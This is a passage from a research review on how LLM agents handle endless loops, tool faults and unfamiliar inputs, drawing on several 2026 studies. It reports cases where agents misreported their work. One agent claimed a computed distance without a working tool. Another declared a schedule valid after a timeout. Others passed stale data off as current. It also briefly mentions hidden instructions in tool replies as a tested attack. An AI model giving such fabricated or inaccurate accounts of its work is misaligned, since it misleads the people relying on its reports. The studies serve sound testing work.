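3. It searches the graph for cycles, or more exactly for groups of points in which every point can reach every other. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can enter it and if it repeats a costly action or makes stored data grow. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as those that read a long list page by page.
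4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can call that agent again. Nor does an exit that depends on the model, because the model might never take it. Bisheng's loop has only an exit of this kind, so it counts as a defect.

A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then reviews the remaining candidates. It can remove candidates but not add any.

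### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, about 33 million lines of code. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 defects in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the projects searched.

| Pattern | Defects | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
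| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

LiteRAG is an example of the retry pattern, and Bisheng is an example of repeated tool calls. In 19 of the 68 cases, the loop also adds to the history, so each pass uses more tokens than the last.

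All six false alarms were loops with a limit that IAL-Scan failed to recognize. One relied on a framework's default limit of three iterations. LangGraph projects account for 23 of the confirmed defects. This is surprising because LangGraph has a default limit, and IAL-Scan accepts default limits as effective. Loops inside a single step could explain some of these defects, but Hou and colleagues don't say how many.

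"Confirmed" means that the researchers agreed on a reading of the code. They did not run the programs to make them loop, and they report no responses from the projects' developers. The results also don't show how often users would encounter an endless loop. LiteRAG's planner asks only once if the first plan is acceptable, and Bisheng's function ends as soon as the model gives an ordinary answer, so both might work for months before a model's output kept them looping. The 0.7% is the share of projects with a detected defect, and the share of runs that never end could be far smaller.

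### How much each part contributes

To see which parts of IAL-Scan matter, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the search on the 264 projects that had candidates:

| Version | Candidates | Alerts after review by GPT-5.5 | Confirmed defects among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 340 | 74 | 68 |
| Without knowledge of frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 |
| Without the filter for agent actions | 1,453 | 87 | 62 |
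| Without the check that a limit covers the cycle | 365 | 70 | 60 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 340 | 340 (no review) | 68 |

The coverage check is the method's central idea, but without it the method misses only eight of the 68 defects it otherwise finds and raises four more false alarms. The effect may be small because GPT-5.5 also checks for limits when it reviews a candidate.

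Without GPT-5.5, only one alert in five is a confirmed defect, but the model is also the least stable part of the system. The graph analysis gave identical candidates in three runs, while the number of confirmed defects left after the model's review was 68, 64 and 60. When three other models were used instead of GPT-5.5, that number ranged from 41 to 54. The paper describes no manual review of the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded in the main run, so some of them may be real defects.

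Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general coding agent could do the same job. They gave OpenAI's Codex the same model, a prompt describing the problem and three minutes per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 defects but raised 140 alerts, almost twice as many as IAL-Scan. It also used about 34 times as many tokens and hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264 projects. A simpler method, which showed the model one file at a time, found 23 defects and raised 183 alerts.

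The design of this comparison favors IAL-Scan. It covers only projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and IAL-Scan could not miss any of the 68 reference defects because they are its own findings. The extra alerts from the other two methods are a better test. They pointed to 239 further places in the code, where the researchers confirmed seven defects that IAL-Scan had missed.

IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known defects, or 91%. Its recall, the share of all real defects that it finds, is unknown and could be much lower, because nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for defects it missed. Nobody appears to have independently replicated the results yet.

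### Loops in bug reports

Hou and colleagues exclude loops that respect every limit but make no progress, because these often can't be seen in the code, but bug reports do include them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied reports from the coding agents Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. They selected 255 bugs that appear only when a model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. Of these, 33 were retry loops, 29 of them in Codex and Gemini-CLI.

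In one Gemini-CLI report, a user asks for a change to a file. The agent calls a text-replacement tool, but the text it tries to replace doesn't exactly match anything in the file, so the tool returns a no-match error. The agent rereads the file, makes the same mistake and continues until it reaches the iteration limit or the user closes the session. The limit works as intended here, so IAL-Scan would have no reason to report the loop.

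Unsuitable tool arguments like this one triggered 19 of the 33 retry loops. In LangChain, such arguments led to a crash in 11 of 12 reports, whereas in Gemini-CLI they led to a retry loop in 13 of 29. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two harnesses handle errors. LangChain often lets the error stop the program, while Gemini-CLI often returns it to the model so that the model can try again, which allows the agent to recover but can also lead to a loop.

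Some developers have added a guard to the harness, such as Gemini-CLI's protection against infinite loops. Exact repeats of a call are easy for a guard to detect, but an agent that keeps rewording a request that can't succeed is much harder to catch.

Retry loops make up 13% of the bugs in this study, but that figure depends on how Chen and colleagues selected the bugs. They started with 3,037 reports that had attracted enough discussion or a proposed fix, then excluded the 2,782 that did not depend on a particular model output. The 33 retry loops are about 1% of the original 3,037 reports. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small share in *When Agents Fail*. Endless loops resulted from 0.9% of the agent bugs they collected from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 0.5% of those from GitHub, while crashes resulted from 61% and 47%. All these figures are shares of bug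 reports, and people may be more likely to report a crash than an agent that wastes a few minutes.

Bugs in the frameworks themselves could also defeat a limit. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. In 3.4% of them, the framework silently ignored a user's setting. A setting can be lost when an optional value never reaches the code that should use it, which caused 2.4% of all the bugs. The paper's example of an ignored setting is the number of graphics processors, but a turn limit is often an optional value too and could be lost in the same way. A further 3.9% of the bugs came from faults in coordinating the work, including mistakes about when to stop. In one case, AutoGen lost track of a loop and ended the run before any agent had acted.

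Finding a limit in the code does not show that the limit works. A tester can check by setting the limit to three turns, giving the agent a tool that always fails and counting the calls before the run ends.

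## Experiments that make an agent's tools fail

The simplest form of fault injection is a tool that always fails. Larger experiments vary the kind of fault and how long it lasts, then compare each faulted run with a clean run of the same task. The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing to more than half. Much of that variation seems to come from how the testers designed the faults rather than from differences between the agents.

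### How testers inject a fault

Every tool call passes through the harness, so testers can put a small program between the agent and its tools. The program intercepts each call and either forwards it or interferes. When the refund agent looks up an order, the program could:

- hold back the reply until the call times out
- return an error code, such as 500 for a server error, 429 for too many requests or 403 for a denied permission
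- return malformed data, such as an order record that breaks off halfway
- return stale data, such as last week's delivery status
- return a plausible wrong answer, such as a price of 540.40 instead of 54.04

Timeouts and error codes are easy for an agent to notice, but stale or wrong data looks like any other reply, so the agent can detect the problem only from the content.

Testers also choose the fault's persistence, or how long it lasts. They can inject transient faults, permanent faults, or intermittent faults, which come and go.

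If each call independently meets a fault with probability f, the chance that a task with n calls meets at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When each tool call has a 10% chance of a fault (f = 10%), about 65% of ten-call tasks hit at least one fault, compared with only 19% of two-call tasks. The same setting is therefore a much harsher test for long tasks than for short ones.

Low exposure can make a fragile agent look robust. Let e be the share of tasks that meet a fault, and h the fraction of its normal success rate that the agent keeps on those tasks. If exposed and unexposed tasks are equally hard, the ratio of faulted to clean success is

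1 − e(1 − h)

An agent that loses half of its successes when it encounters faults (h = 0.5) would have a ratio of 0.68 at 65% exposure and about 0.9 at 19% exposure. A tester who sees only the 0.9 can't tell whether the agent coped well with faults or rarely encountered them.

### Fifteen models that seemed to cope

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The OpenAI models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5 and two settings of GPT-5.2. The Google models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and code, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

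One study split reliability into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. It measured consistency by running each task five times under identical conditions, taking the success rate p for each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1. A task solved four times out of five scores 0.36, and one solved three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

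After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result, as a measure of predictability. Newer models, especially Claude, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they were little better than older models at telling which of their own answers were wrong. To measure safety, a GPT-4o judge searched the traces for broken rules. Recent models broke fewer rules. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

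Robustness comes from three ratios, where A is the share of tasks solved:

R(fault) = min(A(faults) / A(clean), 1)

R(environment) = min(A(changed formats) / A(clean), 1)

R(prompt) = min(A(rephrased tasks) / A(clean), 1)

For the environment test, they changed the format of data but not its content. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", for example, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. For the fault test, an injector interfered with 20% of calls and picked a fault from this mix:

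| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error (500) | 25% |
| Too many requests (429) | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Malformed reply | 3% |
| Empty reply | 2% |

For most models, the fault and environment ratios were close to 1.0 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. The prompt ratio varied much more. Most leading models did almost as well on rephrased airline tasks, but several did much worse on rephrased GAIA questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few valid actions to choose from, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, averaged over consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly.

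They call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but stumble over wording. The two tests may have differed greatly in strength, though. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself repeats a faulted call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. It passes the fault to the agent only if all three attempts fail, so the share of calls that return a fault is

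0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

The paper describes these repeats as the agent's own retries, so the actual program may have worked differently. If it matched the pseudocode, about 19% of ten-call tasks met a fault, rather than the 89% implied by a 20% fault rate per call. An agent that lost half of its successes on the tasks with faults would still have scored about 0.9. Each new call also had an independent chance of failing, so an agent that tried again would almost always have succeeded. In the prompt test, by contrast, every run began with altered wording.

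The prompt test also has a weakness, because rewriting a question can change the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewrite asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Other rewrites might have lost a detail that the agent needed. The filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes very short rewrites but does not check whether the rest keep the original meaning.

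### A loss of 60% under permanent faults

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, got a very different result. They based the faults they tested on bug reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GPT-4o classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects by the type and persistence of the failure. About 70% of the classified failures were explicit errors.

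Iannillo and colleagues' MCP-Injector draws faults in the proportions found in these threads: 91.3% permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. They call this a stress profile because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that has gone by the time they look.

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the planner from the MCP-Bench benchmark. Each combination of model and harness attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the fault injector, with the injector running but changing nothing, and with the injector adding faults. This gave 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 0 to 10.

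With fault injection, the average score for task completion fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. A monitor that counts crashes and timeouts would have missed nearly all of this decline, because 93% of the runs with fault injection still ended normally, compared with 98% of those in which the injector changed nothing. Even among tasks that ended normally under both conditions, the score fell by 57%.

The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.01, where 1 is the full normal score, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to 0.37. Iannillo and colleagues found no benefit from size but can't exclude a modest one. Both models belong to one family and had only a 16,000-token window for reading their history. The larger model wrote longer outputs and met more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), which may have reduced its advantage.

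The injector's design also limits what a better model could have achieved. It draws a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool. In 66% of draws, the fault is a permanent explicit error, which leaves the agent with no working tool for the whole task, so no model could retrieve the data. The losses therefore depended on how much each task needed its tools. They were 97% for a task that used live data about games but only 19% for unit conversions, which a model can do from memory.

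### Why the two results differ

Much of the contrast comes from how long the faults lasted. In the MCP-Injector runs, all but nine of the 1,905 faults that reached agents were permanent. In the Princeton experiment, each fault affected only one call, and repeating the call was usually enough. The results don't contradict each other, because an agent could recover well from brief faults and still do badly when a tool stays broken.

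Exposure to faults probably adds to the gap. At least one fault occurred in 88% of the MCP-Injector runs that had injection switched on. Those runs scored 2.72 on average, compared with 6.93 for the runs without a fault. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because more than half of the runs without a fault made no tool calls.

Model strength is a weaker explanation. Gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B are less capable than the best models in the Princeton study, but most of the 15 models there, including some from 2024, scored well on faults. Gupta (2025) also found small losses with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in *ReliabilityBench*. They succeeded in 98.75% of runs on 20 simple office and shopping tasks when the only faults were short timeouts, and in 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits, a difference of four runs with 80 runs per fault type. None of these studies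 tested the permanent-fault profile on a leading model, and none of the four that compare models includes one released in autumn 2026. A stronger model might at least report the problem more clearly.

Scoring also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The Princeton tasks have right or wrong outcomes, while the MCP-Injector judge can give partial credit. Under either method, an agent that reports a broken tool has failed the task. In one MCP-Injector run, the agent explained that it couldn't use a map search, offered to try another approach, and received zero on every measure. In another, an agent did unit conversions from memory without calling the conversion tool and received 9.8 for task fulfillment. To correct for such answers, Iannillo and colleagues counted fulfillment only when the agent had made reasonable use of its tools, which raised the loss in fulfillment from 58% to 63%.

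Capping the Princeton ratios at 1 can't explain their high values, because a cap can only lower an average. Suppose an agent solves 20 of the 26 airline tasks in one set of runs and 18 in another, purely by chance. If the clean runs are the better set, the ratio is 0.90. If the faulted runs are better, the ratio is 1.11, which the cap reduces to 1. The average of the two is 0.95, although the faults had no effect. The cap also hides noise, since ratios well above 1 would show how much chance affects the results.

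These ratios can also hide failures, because gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. An agent that fails five tasks it had solved before, and solves five it had failed, gets a ratio of 1. Testers can avoid this by comparing each task with its own clean run, as Iannillo and colleagues did.

### Wrong data without an error message

Nine in ten of the Princeton faults carried an error code or a timeout. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, gave equal attention to faults that come without any warning. Their program records every tool response during a clean run, then runs the agent again and replays the same responses with one changed. If the agent makes calls it didn't make before, those go to the real tools. Because the program changes only one response, a tester can see where the two runs diverge.

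The 120 scenarios cover 12 fault types, with ten scenarios each. Forty use visible tool faults: timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed data fields. Another forty use silent data faults: stale values, contradictions between tools, answers to the wrong question and empty results. The remaining forty are deliberate attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply. An agent passes if it handles the fault properly, which includes reporting that a tool has failed.

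| Agent | Visible tool faults (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Without the attacks, the best agent passed 68 of 80 scenarios and the weakest passed 39. Four of the five agents handled visible faults almost perfectly, but all five did much worse when the tool returned bad data without an error. Changing the harness around Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change its total.

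In one scenario, the agent must report the current population of India. The tool normally returns a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion, but the injector replaces it with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, still labeled with its year. Llama and both versions of the Gemini agent presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that the census was out of date and added a newer estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a current figure.

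Visible faults can also lead to false answers. In another scenario, a tool for checking schedules timed out. Llama received no result but still told the user that the schedule was valid. A test that checks only for crashes would pass this run.

Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Their two scoring methods also give different results. Fixed rules decide whether an agent passes, and a language model separately labels how the agent handled the fault. DeepSeek failed 12.5% of the scenarios under the rules, but the language model labeled 55% of DeepSeek's runs as treating faulty data as correct. Mazumder and Lia regard the higher figure as an upper bound because the language model may apply this label too readily. However, its labels for how agents responded agreed well with those of two human annotators (0.87 and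 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the pass counts may be somewhat too high.

### What agents do after a failed call

A success rate doesn't reveal whether an agent kept retrying, gave up or changed its plan. The experiments differ in how much of this they recorded:

| Study | Repeated retries | Giving up | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
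| Iannillo and colleagues | Counted, including long series | Counted as ending without another tool call | Counted as a call to a different tool |
| Mazumder and Lia | Tested only as an added repair | Labeled as stopping with an explanation | Only the point where the runs diverge |
| Gupta | Average number of extra tool calls | Observed in failed runs, but not counted | Not measured |
| Babu and Agrawal | Tested as a recovery method | Allowed as a recovery action | Tested as a recovery method |

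Iannillo and colleagues provide the most detail. They looked at 1,302 tool calls that met a fault and recorded what each agent did next:

| Harness | Called the same tool | Called a different tool | Made no more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% |

The harness appears to affect how a model responds when a tool fails. The MCP-Bench planner writes a new list of tool calls in every round, which makes it easy to switch to another tool. In the other two harnesses, the run ends as soon as the model writes an answer without a tool call, so stopping is easier.

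A call to a different tool doesn't prove that the agent changed its plan, because the planner can send several calls at once and the next one recorded may have been planned before the failure. The last column also doesn't distinguish an agent that admits it failed from one that invents an answer. Agents made about as many calls in runs with faults as in runs without them.

In 38 of the 450 runs with fault injection, or 8%, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The planner accounted for 25 of these. The longest series was 12 calls, and the largest run used 52 tool calls and about 108,000 tokens. Some of the 38 may not strictly be retry loops, because an agent that receives silently corrupted data gets no sign that its calls are failing. Three calls in a row to one tool can also be ordinary work, and Iannillo and colleagues give no count for runs without fault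 injection.

The models' written reasoning suggests why some agents kept retrying. In the planner runs with gpt-oss-120B, the model often guessed that it had used the wrong format and sent the call again with small changes. It did not work out whether the fault was permanent in any of the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined. In a LangChain run about car prices, all three tools repeatedly denied access, which is strong evidence of a permanent fault. The model wrote that the cause might be a permission problem and that it could stop, but it kept retrying until it ran out of turns.

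Agents can also give up too soon. Gupta observed that some agents abandoned a task after a rate-limit error, although waiting and trying again would often have worked. To find out whether an agent can tell transient faults from permanent ones, testers need both kinds in the same set of tasks, with error messages that give it a fair chance to do so. If all the faults were of one kind, an agent could do well by always retrying or by never retrying.

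### Recovery methods under injected faults

Retrying works well when the fault is brief. Mazumder and Lia added an automatic retry to Llama's tools, which repeats a failed call before returning a result to the model. Llama then passed all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. The number of scenarios it passed also rose from 5 to 10 for server errors and from 3 to 10 for denied permissions.

The result for denied permissions seems to overstate how much retries help. A real permission problem rarely disappears when a program repeats the call a moment later. The injected one did because the injector changes only one response, so the second attempt reached a working tool. A tester who trusted this result might add retries that, in actual use, only delay telling the user about the problem.

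Retrying did not help with silent data faults. Llama passed 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios without retrying and 3 with it. No error triggers a retry in these cases, and asking again for an outdated record would return the same record. Adding checks on the structure of the data raised the score for empty results from 1 to 4, and all the repairs together raised it to 7. Scores for stale values, contradictions and irrelevant answers hardly improved with any of the repairs. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking dates, comparing answers across calls and testing whether a reply fits the question.

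Small changes in these scores mean little because the scores vary between runs. Without any repair, Llama passed 8 of the ten server-error scenarios in one set of runs and 5 of the same ten in another. The rise from 3 to 10 for timeouts is much larger than that difference, but a gain of two or three scenarios may not reflect a real improvement.

A more elaborate method is to have the model reflect on a failure before it continues. Gupta compared a simple loop of reasoning and acting with one that adds this reflection. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and needed 1.2 extra tool calls per fault, while the reflecting agent recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and needed 1.8. The difference in recovery could be due to chance because there were so few faults, but there was no sign that reflection helped.

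Gupta's figures for how much faults reduce success overall are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, success falls by 7.5% for the simple agent and 10% for the reflecting one. In another, agents that face a mixture of faults succeed 96.25% of the time, less than a percentage point below the 96.9% reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash on tasks with their original wording.

The agent can also discard its plan and make a new one. Babu and Agrawal included full replanning in the comparison where their classifying harness beat plain retries. With one recovery attempt allowed, replanning succeeded 88.2% of the time, better than plain retries but worse than the classifying harness. In their main comparison, it succeeded 93.8% of the time, slightly less often than plain retries. A new plan can avoid a tool that no longer works, but it also throws away completed work, which is wasteful if the fault was a brief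 timeout or a badly formatted argument.

The main benchmark compares recovery rules using scripted tools and fixed fault schedules, so it can't show how well a language model would choose a repair on its own. A smaller test with a live model confirmed only that the same harness works when a model selects the tools and writes the answers.

Babu and Agrawal also tested what happens when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result without raising an error. A harness that checked results before returning them delivered none of these wrong answers, while methods without a check delivered some. However, these errors were designed for the benchmark. An outdated census figure or a misplaced decimal point is harder to catch in actual use, because the harness needs an independent way to detect that the result is wrong.

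## Experiments with inputs outside an agent's training or instructions

Testers know exactly what they changed when they break a tool, but they are less sure whether an input is unfamiliar to an agent. An input is out of distribution only relative to the model's training data, which developers rarely disclose. If a refund agent handles a strange request well, it may have worked out the answer from the policy, or its model may have been trained on many similar requests, and testers can seldom prove which.

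An agent's input includes tool descriptions and tool results as well as the user's message, so an agent can encounter unfamiliar input halfway through a routine request.

A benchmark's held-out tasks can be too similar to its training tasks to test how an agent handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It completed 94.1% of the official "unseen" tasks, more than a rule-based expert program (89.6%). But the unseen tasks come from the same six types as the training tasks. The researchers therefore made a stricter split that holds back whole types, so that an agent trained to clean objects might have to heat one.

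Testers who don't know what data an agent was trained on can test unfamiliar inputs in three ways. They can train their own agent on known data and then change its surroundings. They can also break assumptions that ordinary benchmarks keep, or write requests that the agent's instructions don't cover. The last approach needs no knowledge of the training data, because the tester can read the instructions.

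### An agent trained on one set of tools and tested on another

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied inputs outside an agent's training in a project called OpenAgent. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing and replaced the place names with random strings so that a model couldn't answer from memory. In a typical question, the agent has to find a place's phone number by using the name to look up the coordinates, then the coordinates to look up the number. Some questions take six steps.

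The researchers trained two versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 questions. One learned by imitating correct runs (supervised fine-tuning), and the other by attempting the questions and earning a reward for correct answers in the right format (reinforcement learning). On 880 test questions with nothing changed, the original model scored 29.3%, the supervised version 82.3% and the reinforcement learning version 91.4%.

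Lv and colleagues then changed the query, the available actions, the observations that tools return, or all of these at once by moving to a new domain:

| What changed | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Query: vaguer or indirect wording | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Query: irrelevant text added | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Action: a tool has a random name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Action: a familiar tool has a new purpose | 49.8% | 68.7% |
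| Action: tools work in the reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Observation: a tool returns an error | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Observation: a tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Observation: an error names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Domain: medical services instead of places | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Each figure for a single altered tool is the average of three tests, each altering a different tool. As with low exposure to faults, these averages understate the difficulty because some questions don't need the altered tool.

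The reinforcement version was more robust in most tests, but not all. The difference was largest when an error message named a replacement tool. The reinforcement version usually switched to it, while the supervised version often continued as if the original call had worked. The supervised version did better when the question contained extra text, losing only 9% of its accuracy while the reinforcement version lost a third.

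Swapping the tools' inputs and outputs cut both versions to about 48% of their normal accuracy. In training, for example, one tool found a place's name from its phone number, but in the test a tool found the phone number from the name. Both versions often followed the old order, even though the tool descriptions explained the new one.

To measure persistence with a broken tool, Lv and colleagues score each run as

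e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of failed attempts. One attempt scores 1, two score 0.37 and three score 0.14. When the distance tool returned an error, the supervised version averaged 0.006, which would take about six attempts. Yet its tool calls per question barely rose, from 2.88 to 2.90. The low score therefore probably reflects runs that never tried another tool, and a tester who read it as a sign of retry loops would be wrong.

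Some test questions had no answer because a necessary tool was unavailable and nothing could replace it. The supervised version declined to answer in 0.2% of these cases. In one run without the distance tool, it reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 meters. In the same situation, the reinforcement version noted that the tool was unavailable, then told the user to assume about 10,000 meters. In another run, it correctly declined to answer. The reinforcement version's training may explain why it guessed. A correct answer earned 0.8 of the reward and correct formatting earned 0.2. Every training question had an answer, so declining never earned the 0.8.

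### Adding disturbances to the training data

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the supervised training runs. Some altered runs contain an unexpected tool result followed by a sensible correction, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and others use rewritten tool names and descriptions. When a familiar tool got a new purpose, the supervised version trained on the altered data lost 4% of its normal accuracy, compared with 50% before. When an error named a replacement tool, the loss fell from 45% to 5%. When the model faced a tool that had stopped working, its refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

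The reported gain on reversed tools is less clear. The loss falls from 28% before the remedy to 10% after it in the comparison, but the detailed results show a loss of 52% before the remedy. The 28% matches the detailed result for the medical domain at every stage of training, so the two tests may be mixed up in the paper.

Agents learned something different from each kind of alteration. An agent trained only on unexpected results and corrections refused 1.7% of the time when a tool had permanently failed. One trained only on fatal errors and refusals refused 99.2% of the time, but lost 37% of its accuracy when it should have switched tools. Recovering from an error and recognizing one that can't be fixed appear to be separate skills, at least in this model.

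After this training, a dead tool is no longer outside the training data, so the result shows that a model can learn to refuse in a situation its developers anticipated. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody anticipated. Lv and colleagues don't report how often the improved agent refuses questions it could answer, although its accuracy on the solvable tests suggests this was uncommon. They repeated the main experiments with a real driving-distance service in place of one simulated tool and saw the same patterns. All the results come from one small model with narrow training, and larger general-purpose models may behave differently.

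### A puzzle with hidden and changing rules

In ordinary benchmarks, the rules are known, the tools are accurate and the environment doesn't change while the agent works. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) designed a grid puzzle where none of these conditions holds. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door within a limited number of steps, for example 200. It sees only the 5×5 area around it, and up to a fifth of those cells may be shown incorrectly.

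The grid also contains special tiles with a hidden rule. If the agent has plenty of energy, the tile becomes a key fragment half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, it becomes another hazard. Otherwise it turns into empty floor. Hazards spread, and movement becomes less reliable when the "weather" changes, which can happen every 25 steps. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to a fixed tile, and after 100 steps its actions become less reliable or use more energy. The agent can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells.

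Five models each played 50 games on every grid size, with all the disturbances switched on:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but the ranking changed with the grid size. Each result comes from 50 games, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Newer models were released later in 2026, so these rates don't describe the best current agents.

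Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a gap between solving a task under ideal conditions and coping with realistic ones. Their main experiment can't measure this gap because it includes no games with the disturbances switched off. Even a perfect player might not win every game. The agent needs three key fragments, but the default map has only two, along with two rule tiles. If the third fragment had to come from a rule tile, and each tile had a 50% chance of giving one, a perfect player would win only 75% of games. Hidden cells can also supply fragments, so the highest possible success rate is uncertain.

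The models' strategies are easier to interpret than their success rates. Qwen3 spent much of its energy early on, trying out tiles with little scouting. The other models scouted first and then mostly moved. GPT-5 mini scouted the most and won in the fewest steps, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka read as a sign that it had inferred an unstated goal of efficiency. But the prompt said that actions have costs, and the step counts cover only games that the model won, so a model that won only easy games would look efficient.

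They also tested each disturbance on its own, and some made agents do better. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it jumped to the fixed tile every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. These tests used only five games per setting, so one game changes a result by 20 percentage points. They can suggest which disturbance to study next, but can't establish how an agent responds to it.

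### When to ask, decline, escalate or proceed

In the grid puzzle, the agent always has something to try. A customer-service agent may do better to stop. The right response depends on what is missing:

- The agent should proceed if the request is clear, the policy allows it and the tools work. It should also proceed when a detail is missing but makes no difference to the outcome.
- It should ask if the user can supply a missing fact that would change the action.
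- It should decline if the policy forbids the request, or if nobody could fulfill it.
- It should escalate, or pass the case to a person, if the instructions conflict or don't cover the case, or if a person has a tool or authority that the agent lacks.

Costs decide the borderline cases. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong action costs W and a question costs A. Guessing has an expected cost of pW, so asking is better when

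p > A / W

If a wrong refund is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. It should ask much less often when a wrong guess is easy to undo.

Lv and colleagues tested missing information by deleting necessary details from questions. One question became "What is the adname for?", where "adname" means the name of a district. The supervised version claimed to have looked it up and answered "adname". Another asked for the distance between two points but lacked one latitude. The reinforcement version copied the other point's latitude and reported 8,312 meters. The test counts a refusal as correct, but in a conversation a better agent would ask for the missing detail, and a scoring rule that accepts only refusals could penalize it for asking.

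Neither this experiment nor the grid puzzle covers contradictory instructions. Mazumder and Lia's contradictions between tools are a related case, but an agent can sometimes check which tool is right. When two instructions conflict, more evidence may not resolve the conflict, and the agent needs a rule for which instruction takes precedence or a person with the authority to decide.

### Tasks that have become impossible

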